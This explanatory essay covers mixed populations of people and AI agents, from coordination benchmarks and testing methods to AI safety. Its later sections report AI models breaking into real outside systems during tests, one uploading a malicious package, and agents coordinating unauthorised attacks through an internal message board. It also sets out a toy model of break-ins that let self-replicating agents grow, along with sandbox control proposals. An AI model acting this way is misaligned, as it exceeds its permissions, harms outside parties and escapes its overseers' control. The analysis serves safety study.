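In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games such as chess and Go, but in cooperative games it can produce conventions that other agents don't share. Suppose two players must press the same button without talking. Matching on any of four identical blue buttons earns 10 points, and matching on the one red button earns 9. An agent trained in self-play settles on a particular blue button and always scores 10 with a copy of itself. A second agent, trained separately, may settle on a different blue button, so the two can expect only 10/4 = 2.5 points. If both choose red, they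 get 9. Red is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only button that stands out.

Researchers distinguish two versions of the problem. In zero-shot coordination, an agent must work with partners that learned separately but by the same method. Ad hoc teamwork is harder because the partners may have learned in any way, and some may be people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, compared methods for ad hoc teamwork in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero.

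The test partners were programs that had learned from 101,096 two-player games between people on a Hanabi website. Dizdarević and colleagues released only 1,858 of these games for training, so that methods had to make good use of limited human data.

| How the agent learned | Average score with human-like partners |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, which discourages private codes and uses no human data | 21.04 |
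| Practising with a program that imitates people | 19.41 |
| Practising with a varied set of self-play agents | 14.01 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, an LLM told the website's conventions | 9.91 |
| Imitating people | 2.12 |

The agents in the second and last rows learned from the same human games, so the 17-point difference comes from how they used those games. An imitator has little to copy in positions that people rarely reach, but an agent that practises with the imitator learns to recover from them. The human data were therefore much more useful for building a practice partner than as a model for the agent to copy. This may be a better lesson for designers than the one from Takko and colleagues' bots.

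The partners in this test were still programs that had all learned one website's conventions. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used real people. Two agents trained with human data did better than experts at playing with varied strangers, although the experts did better with one another. The experiment gave agents random usernames and delayed their moves to hide which players were machines, so it did not measure any machine penalty.

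Researchers have since tried to prepare agents for a wider range of partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, report that practising with varied partners often does not prepare an agent for new ones. Blocking certain game situations during training exposed their agents to many kinds of poor partner, and the agents then worked better with both people and programs. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that guesses its partner's intention and picks a matching strategy from those it has learned. The agent may fail to tell partners apart if the concepts it uses to describe them are too coarse.

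Other recent work uses what partners can see. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2026) trained agents to look at the same conspicuous objects as their partners, which a stranger can do without learning a code. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, 2026) trained agents to estimate what a partner is doing when that partner is out of view. Their method had the highest average score on three benchmarks, and a trial with people supported the method.

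LLM agents can explain themselves in words, but they still have to agree on what the words mean. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a small maze with about half the squares hidden from each, and required them to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves of the map. In one failure, an agent gave positions as row and column while its copy read them as column and row.

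OpenAI's o3 and its weaker GPT-4.1 mini also did better together when o3 spoke first. They scored 0.77 in that order and 0.62 when the weaker model opened, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. The stronger model tended to adopt the weaker one's vague style. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models. A mixture of models that helps a population spread out over two roads may therefore make it harder for its members to work together. The models date from 2025, and the gap may differ in size for newer ones.

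### What Melting Pot and Concordia measure

Melting Pot is a collection of tests that Google DeepMind released in 2021. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 scenarios, each of which places the tested agents in a small game world with a background population of agents they have never met. The tested agents already know the game world, so the score reflects how well they handle unfamiliar agents, as *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains. In the contest version, the score is the tested agents' average reward, scaled so that 0 matches the worst reference agent and 1 matches the best, according to *Beyond the high score* (2025).

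The Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, applied the same idea to LLM agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams entered agents in five text-based settings, including haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to strike. All the agents ran on the same small model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

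In "resident" scenarios, copies of the entrant's agent were the majority, which tested whether they kept cooperating when a few members of the group behaved differently. In "visitor" scenarios, the entrant's agent was in the minority and had to adjust to the habits of the others. The final test used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible result, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several entrants reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests overfitting. Results from a small 2024 model are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the resident and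 visitor modes remain useful for testing them.

Neither suite tests agents in a mixed population, since every partner is a machine. Melting Pot's score also leaves out how the background population fares, so an agent could score well at its partners' expense.

### A test in eight steps

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that reserves charging points for drivers of electric cars. The studies of mixed groups suggest the following order of work:

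1. Name the population and the shared resource. The company needs to know how many drivers and charging points there are, which other booking agents are in use, what each of them can see, and how long a driver waits when a station is full. These facts provide a benchmark. In the two-road game, the travel-time formula showed before anyone played that no group could average less than 60 minutes.

2. Run groups of people only and groups of agents only. They should run alongside the mixed groups with the same instructions and, for people, the same pay. Ezaki and colleagues ran their all-human groups about two weeks before the mixed ones, so they treat them only as background. A simple learning program cannot stand in for the real agents. Adding travel times to the broadcast made groups of GPT agents more balanced but made groups of simple learners much less balanced.

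3. Vary the share of agents, using at least three mixed groups of different composition. Groups of 20 with five or ten agents were about as fast as all-human groups, so a test that stopped there would have found no problem for the group as a whole. Call a group's imbalance the average distance of a road's share from one half. If all *K* agents take the same road, the imbalance can't fall below *K*/20 − ½ once *K* is above ten, however well people respond. It averaged 0.07 with five agents, 0.09 with ten and 0.26 with 15.

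4. Swap the model families. The charging company can't choose which models its rivals use, and models respond differently to the same situation. It should also record exact versions. The name "GPT-6 Luna" does not refer to a dated version, so the same request could reach a different model later.

5. Change the messages that agents receive. Ezaki and colleagues tried two other wordings of the traffic warning. One produced the same jam, while the other cut the average trip to 83 minutes and left about a quarter of the agents switching roads each day. Messages should also change partway through a run. When groups that had been receiving travel times began to receive the tip and warning on day 31, their average trip went from 72 minutes to between 91 and 96.

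6. Run long enough for habits to form. In groups with ten agents, the share of people taking the road that the agents avoided rose from 64% in the first few days to 87% in the last ten. A short test would have missed much of that. Longer sessions tire people, though, so returning on several days may be better than one long sitting.

7. Report results for people and agents separately. In the mixed groups, 129 of the 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes and none of the 240 agents did. A charging agent that sends its own customers to the back of the queue might look harmless in the average for the whole town.

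8. Check how people treat one another afterwards. Each person could play a short cooperation game with a stranger from another group, and the company could compare people who had met agents with people who had not. Harrell and Traeger's experiments provide a model, including a way to check whether meeting bots has made people doubt that their new partner is human.

### How many groups are enough?

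Ezaki and colleagues' mixed experiment had 480 seats, half for people and half for agents, but it did not have 480 independent observations. One commuter's slow trip depends on what the other 19 do, so the members of a group share their good and bad days. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of members by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between members' results. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, 480 members carry as much information about an average as

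480 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 46

independent ones. With a correlation of 1, the figure is 24, the number of groups. Imbalance belongs to the group as a whole, so there are only 24 measurements of it however many people take part.

The 24 groups formed eight blocks. Each block had one group with five agents, one with ten and one with 15. Subtracting the imbalance with five agents from the imbalance with 15 gives one comparison per block, or eight in all. The differences ranged from 0.153 to 0.230, and all were positive. If the number of agents made no difference, each block would be as likely to give a negative difference as a positive one. The chance of eight positives would then be

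(1/2)⁸ = 1/256 ≈ 0.004.

This test needs at least five blocks to give a P value below 0.05, and with only five, all of them must agree. With eight blocks, one can disagree, since even a test that counts only the signs would give P = 9/256, or about 0.035, if seven of the eight were positive. If the effect were large enough to give each block a 95% chance of a positive result, at least seven of the eight would be positive 94% of the time. If the chance were 80%, this would happen only about half the time, and the company would need more blocks.

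The blocks must also be independent, but shared recruitment sessions linked some of Ezaki and colleagues' blocks. Their strictest check leaves only two independent units, so its P value can't fall below 0.25. A company could avoid this by recruiting each block on a different day and randomly assigning people to groups within the block.

### Which steps need people

The steps that involve only agents are cheap. A 60-day run of the two-road game with 50 agents takes 2,950 choices by the model, so a developer can try many models, messages and group sizes. Mixed groups cost more because they need human participants. Ezaki and colleagues paid each person £4.50 plus a bonus of up to £2, or at most £1,560 for the 240 people in the final sample. Adding an all-human group to every block would raise the number of people to 400 and the maximum to £2,600. Recruitment platform fees and failed sessions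 would add to this, but the total would still be small for a company about to release an agent to millions of customers.

It makes sense to use agent-only runs to find the riskiest models and messages and then test those with people, but the runs can't replace the human tests. From their simulations, Takko and colleagues expected mixed groups to finish faster than groups of people alone, but the mixed groups were slower. In the two-road game, the agent-only runs overstated the delay for a group with 15 agents and could not show how unequally the delay would be distributed. Language models could play the human parts at little cost, but only if they adapt to agents as people do.

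### How an agent can pass and still fail

Developers may tune an agent to the test, as some Concordia entrants seem to have done. Dizdarević and colleagues guard against this by keeping their human-like partners on their own server. Each entrant must register in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. A company could have another team choose the final partners and messages and keep them secret until the agent is finished.

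An agent may also pass because the test left out a condition that matters in use. People cooperate less with partners they know to be machines, so a test with covert agents is a poor guide to how people will treat an agent that must disclose what it is. A group of 20 may behave differently from a population of 10,000, as the word-matching games showed. The flash crash came on a day when buyers were already scarce, so a market test should include shortages and sudden large orders. Customers and rival companies have months to find an agent's weaknesses, far longer than volunteers who meet it for one session.

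Finally, the population can change after the test. If a rival updates its model, thousands of agents may start behaving differently on the same day, even though the company's own agent has not changed. The company can rerun the agent-only steps whenever a widely used model changes. To learn whether people have changed their habits too, it has to keep measuring waiting times after release, separately for drivers who book for themselves and drivers who book through an agent.

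## Do lessons from simple bots and small groups hold for advanced AI?

The charging agent in the eight-step test would probably run on a large language model, but much of the evidence behind the test comes from simpler programs. The bots in the colouring game followed a short rule for at most five minutes, and many of the bots in the public goods games gave either everything or nothing. An agent that plans, negotiates and remembers may behave so differently that we can learn little about it from these results.

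### From simple programs to language models

Researchers have checked some of the older findings again with LLM agents:

| Finding | Earlier programs | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| People cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine | Yes, in many experiments | Yes, when ChatGPT decided for another person; no gap in cooperation rates with GPT-4 agents told to be fair |
| Machines that react alike overload a shared resource | Yes, in the flash crash | Yes, on the two roads and in the freight market, with large differences between models |
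| A little randomness frees a stuck group | Yes, in the colouring game | No direct repeat known; more random output did not free GPT agents on the two roads |
| Constant cooperators raise cooperation | Sometimes | No direct repeat known; students cooperated less with GPT-4 agents told to be cooperative than with one another |
| Meeting a machine lowers cooperation with the next person | Yes, in two experiments | No direct repeat known |
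| People keep a useful strategy after the machines leave | Yes, in 9 of 15 populations | No direct repeat known |

The overloading result carries over well to advanced AI because it depends more on the situation than on the machine. If every commuter takes the same road, it jams whether a language model or a simple script chose it. A more capable agent can only change how alike the choices are, and newer models do not always make more varied choices. Something similar may hold for prices. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which LLM agents in competitive markets colluded and divided the market without being told to, a result that resembles the German petrol station case.

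The benefit of randomness depends much more on the machine. An LLM agent has no setting equivalent to the 10% randomness that helped the colouring groups, so a designer would have to search for the right amount again.

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, make a more modest case for the simple experiments. They concede that hard-coded agents, whose rules a programmer fixes in advance, are far from today's agents. Such agents are still useful because researchers can work out mathematically how a few of them affect a population whose other members adapt. This gives an intuition about the size of the effect, which they want experiments to test. They still cite the 2017 colouring game for their claim that a few bots can improve human coordination.

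That intuition could fail where it relies on the bots not changing their behavior. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe machines as predictable, persistent and harder to influence than people. That description fits a bot that always cooperates, but it fits LLM agents badly, since many of them adopted the majority's opinion in the opinion experiments.

The short duration of the experiments is a separate weakness. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), research on people and AI has revealed much about individual reactions but lacks long-term studies of whole populations. The long records mostly concern simple bots, such as those on Wikipedia, while experiments with LLM agents run from a few rounds to 100 simulated days. The Go data are a partial exception, because they follow professionals for about five years after superhuman programs arrived. But Go programs cannot bargain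 with their opponents or persuade them, so evidence is scarcest for the case that matters most, in which capable general agents live among people for years.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments that mix people and machines need human volunteers, and researchers increasingly use language models in their place. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works by rerunning a large human experiment with LLM agents replacing all the participants (*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*).

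The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network. In each round, a player chose the same action towards all their neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. Two defectors earned nothing. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. In a control version, the links changed every round. The prompts called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make models less likely to recognise the game.

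Nine open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, produced very different levels of cooperation. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues continued with the one closest to the human results, a version of Meta's Llama 4. Its groups reproduced the shape of the human curve, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Like the human groups, they also cooperated about equally on the two fixed networks. The resemblance got weaker when the researchers looked at individuals:

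| Network | People: average cooperation (spread) | Llama 4 agents: average cooperation (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed links | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed links | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing links | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, changing links | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points. On the grid with changing links, some people cooperated nearly always and others hardly ever, while the agents all cooperated at similar rates. The averages also differ by four to nine points, so the agents match the shape of the group-level results but not their exact values. Some of that match also comes from picking the best of nine models on the same human data.

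The agents' decision rules differed more from people's. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how likely a player was to cooperate given what the neighbours had just done. For agents on the fixed grid that had cooperated in the previous round, this probability typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. Those that had defected responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random made the fluctuations in the fixed networks more lifelike, but still left a gap of about 26 points where it had been 40.

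Two populations can have the same total for different reasons, and then respond differently to a change. Suppose everyone in one population cooperates 40% of the time whatever the neighbours do. In another, the chance of cooperating is 20% plus half the share of neighbours who cooperate. If *x* is the cooperation rate, the second population settles where *x* = 0.2 + 0.5*x*, which is also 40%. Now replace one of each person's four neighbours with a bot that always cooperates. The first population stays at 40%. In the second,

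*x* = 0.2 + 0.5(0.75*x* + 0.25), which gives *x* = 52%.

A researcher who matched only the total could not tell which of these answers to expect. This is a serious defect in a stand-in, because the study of mixed populations is largely about the effects of adding machines.

Simulated people still have uses. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that a simulation that matches the human total may be enough to forecast totals under conditions close to the original experiment, and that models checked against human data could explore conditions too large or awkward to test with volunteers. The objection does not apply when researchers are studying the language models themselves. An experiment with fifty GPT agents on two roads directly tests how GPT agents behave, and is doubtful evidence only when someone uses it to forecast what human commuters would do.

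### Actors and their owners

Another objection is that calling machines "a new class of actors" hides the people behind them. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, quoted in *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020), says that algorithms "are not autonomous technical objects, but complex sociotechnical systems". He thinks people leave an imprint on every part of an algorithm. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues that analysing AI as if it were a person is mostly a dead end for establishing accountability, and proposes treating an AI system as the outcome of political processes.

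Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that a law describing AI as "making a decision" blurs the difference between a program's output and an institution's choice to act on it. Instead of saying "AI verifies identity", it recommends that a statute name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold it uses. *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (Floridi and Nobre, 2024) traces the problem to borrowed vocabulary. For example, "attention" in a neural network is a way of weighting words and has little to do with a person concentrating. Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform the language by decree.

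Rahwan and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2019. They argued that people remain responsible for what machines do, just as owners are responsible when their dogs bite. They also warned against treating machines too much like people or animals, partly because engineers can take programs apart in ways that biologists cannot with living animals. They responded to the worry that the word "agent" distracts from training data by saying that researchers should study how behaviour changes when the data and surroundings change.

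The two attitudes seem able to coexist on Wikipedia. Researchers who study it count bots as participants in the network, while editors who complain about a bot's enforcement seem to regard it as an extension of its owner. In organisations too, a system's authority can come from workplace rules, as Yasseri and colleagues note, and those rules can be traced to people.

The dog analogy is weaker for populations, because a dog usually has one owner and there is one bite to account for. In the two-road jam, 50 agents each made a defensible choice, and the model's developer, the people who deployed it and the operator of the traffic broadcast all contributed to the result. Han and colleagues also point out that models of mixed populations usually treat agents as independent, although one company may own thousands of them or run them for an interest group. They propose models with two levels, one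 for the agents and one for the organisations behind them. This is the most useful form of the critics' complaint, because leaving out the owners would lead to wrong forecasts as well as misplaced blame.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) defends the word "actor" by comparing AI systems to corporations. It argues that courts and governments treat corporations as actors without supposing that they are conscious, and that institutions already respond to AI systems in a similar way. The comparison may help the critics more than the defence, because people negotiate with a corporation and sue it instead of its shareholders, and the critics fear that AI systems will shield their owners in the same way.

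Avoiding human comparisons also leads to mistakes. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes a bias he calls anthropofabulation, in which critics score machines against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, they fault neural networks for being opaque and for gaming their rewards, although people cannot fully explain their own decisions and game their incentives too. Someone who assumed that human groups never herd would likewise misjudge an AI group that does. Measuring people in the same task, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did, addresses both mistakes.

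### One dangerous system or many ordinary ones

Tsvetkova and colleagues ended their 2024 review by advising policymakers to approach AI as many different machines and not as a single threat to humanity's survival. They argued that flash crashes happen when machines share information, speed and goals, so policy should protect variety among machines while designers pursue superintelligence. In an interview for LSE's *Society, AI and tech*, Tsvetkova said the future of AI "doesn't need to be scary", because simple AI is already everywhere and social scientists have methods for studying it.

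Events in 2026 strengthened the case for the opposite priority. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

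A variety of models offers little protection against one model that can do serious damage alone, and may even make such a model more likely to exist. Suppose each newly developed model has a 2% chance of a dangerous flaw, independently of the others. If everyone uses one model, the chance that a dangerous one is in circulation is 2%. With ten different models, it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Variety among systems helps when harm requires most of them to fail together, as in a market crash, because ten independent failures at once are extremely unlikely. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, and also on whether people could recover. Most share prices recovered within half an hour of the flash crash, but a capable system that resisted correction might prevent any recovery.

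The incidents don't settle this question. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and a model that breaks into a company while believing it is in an exercise is very different from one that seizes control of anything. One of the year's most serious cases also involved a group. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) recounts how agents at OpenAI set up a message board on the company's internal systems, shared what they had learned about vulnerabilities and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluating one agent at a time would not have revealed the coordination, and a policy concerned only with variety among machines would not have covered the agents' ability to break in.

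### General ability spread across a group

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take a position between the two priorities. They accept that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do any task people routinely do, could be very dangerous, but they think it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of AGI.

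They give the example of a financial report that no single agent can write. One agent takes the order and delegates the work. Another searches for company filings, a third extracts the revenue figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trend. The first agent then assembles the report. If enough agents could find and hire one another through shared communication standards, the network might handle nearly any task, even though no single agent could.

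The main reason to expect this patchwork is that a top model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each job to the right one. The density of the network depends on how hard it is to set up and connect agents. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better program for dividing up work. People might belong to the patchwork too, for example by doing physical jobs for agents that set all the goals. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a weaker form of the same hypothesis, but it is also an extreme kind of mixed population, because the machines direct the people.

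Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours, but this premise quickly became outdated. By late 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single model may reach general ability before any patchwork does. The argument from cost holds up better, since even a fully general model may be a wasteful way to do simple work.

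A patchwork would be hard to recognise because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

Their main proposal is to let agents trade and cooperate inside sandbox economies, which are virtual markets that designers partly or completely separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted channels, and a person would check code, payments or messages before they affected the real world. The four layers of defence are the market's rules and incentives, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation.

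Layers of safeguards multiply protection only if they fail for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and the misses are independent, all four miss one in 10,000. If the same flaw defeats all of them, they still miss one in ten. A monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches could share their flaws, because copies of a model tend to respond alike, as they do when they crowd onto one road.

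Insulation is also harder to maintain than to specify. Anthropic's tests were supposed to be simulations, but because of one configuration error they were not. A perfectly sealed sandbox is of limited use to a customer who wants an agent to book a real charging point, so owners would face constant pressure to open it. Human checks on every output would slow agents to the speed of the people checking. The proposal is probably most practical for testing groups of agents before release, and for a few high-risk activities afterwards.

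Tomašev and colleagues propose the market in addition to aligning agents, and say that developers must still safeguard each individual agent. Their position therefore adds a task to the case for focusing on one dangerous system without weakening it.

### A threshold in the size of a population

The groups in the mixed road experiment had 20 members. Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on an unsolved mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They give a reason why tests on small groups might miss a danger in large ones, even if the agents are identical.

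They consider misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. In each round, the agents try to add members, while defenders shut some down or their stolen access expires. Let *N* be the number of agents, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, *κ* the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and *μ* the share lost each round. The expected change in one round is

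*N*(*κp* − *μ*).

The population grows if *p* is above *μ*/*κ* and shrinks if it is below. If agents work separately, *p* does not depend on *N*, so the size of the group does not affect whether it grows. If they pool their discoveries, *p* rises with *N*, so a small group can shrink under conditions where a larger one would grow.

An animal population that relies on cooperation can die out below a critical size and expand above it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who helped discover in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

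Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a success doubles the group (*κ* = 1), defenders remove 20% of the agents each round (*μ* = 0.2), and a lone agent succeeds 5% of the time. Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through branching possibilities, which implies that the chance of failure shrinks by a constant proportion each time the group grows tenfold. If that proportion is 11%, then *p* = 1 − 0.95 × *N*^(−0.05):

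| Agents | Chance of success | Expected change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −15% |
| 10 | 15% | −5% |
| 31 | 20% | 0% |
| 100 | 25% | +5% |
| 1,000 | 33% | +13% |

A tester who released ten agents in a controlled network would usually see them die out, but 100 of the same agents would be expected to multiply. The critical size is also lower for better agents. If a lone agent succeeded 10% of the time, it would drop from 31 to about 11, so a population limit that was safe for one model could be unsafe for its successor.

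Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and do not intend it to make precise predictions. It assumes that computers to break into never run short and that defenders catch the same share of agents at every group size. A large group is probably easier to notice, which would slow or stop its growth. The formula also describes averages, so a small group can grow past the threshold by luck. With the numbers above, a group of ten agents that succeeded twice in a row would grow to about 32, and the chance of this is nearly 3%.

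There is some evidence for the key assumption that groups are better at breaking in. Crawley and Tanaka cite work in which coordinated teams exploited software vulnerabilities better than a single agent did. Whether a threshold exists in practice depends on how fast this advantage grows with group size, which can't be derived from the model. Crawley and Tanaka propose to measure it through "population pacing", releasing larger and larger groups in controlled settings and estimating the critical size before going further. Testers would repeat the estimate for each new generation of models.

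Group size can matter even without break-ins. In the word-matching games, some groups became predictable only when they had thousands of members. Larger tests therefore check for two dangers, groups that expand by themselves and shared preferences that appear only in large groups.

### Societies of agents alone

Lee and colleagues would make such large groups a subject of their own. Their paper, from November 2026, argues that societies of AI agents are neither big collections of individual agents nor imitations of human society, and that researchers should study them directly. It sets four conditions for a population to count as one:

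- Each agent pursues its own objective, or its user's, even when this conflicts with others.
- A platform sets common rules and enforces them.
- Agents make their own decisions.
- There are many agents, and they keep interacting over time.

By this standard, a planner, a programmer and a reviewer that cooperate on one piece of software are a single system. Chatbots that serve a billion users are not a society either, because they form no lasting relationships with one another. Lee and colleagues think that nobody has yet built a population that meets all four conditions. They want platforms where researchers can vary each condition, such as how much freedom agents have or how often the platform audits them, to see which ones produce herding or collusion.

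Their treatment of finance is the least convincing part. They describe trading algorithms as a society of the firms that run them, because the programs carry out strategies that people chose, and attribute any collective pattern to those human choices. This answers the complaint that the word "actor" hides owners. But no firm chose the rapid passing of contracts in the flash crash, and the programs that did it had little autonomy in Lee and colleagues' sense. If researchers waited for autonomous agents, they would leave out one of the best-documented collective failures of machines.

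Studying agents alone makes sense where most of the interaction is between agents, and it is much cheaper than recruiting volunteers. It could also isolate effects that people in a mixed group might hide, as the five human commuters did when they took the road that 15 agents had left empty. But the first condition allows an agent to have the same objective as its user. If 1,000 shopping agents herd towards one seller, 1,000 people pay the higher price, and those people can change their instructions or stop using the agent. An experiment without them would show how the herd forms but not how long they would tolerate it.
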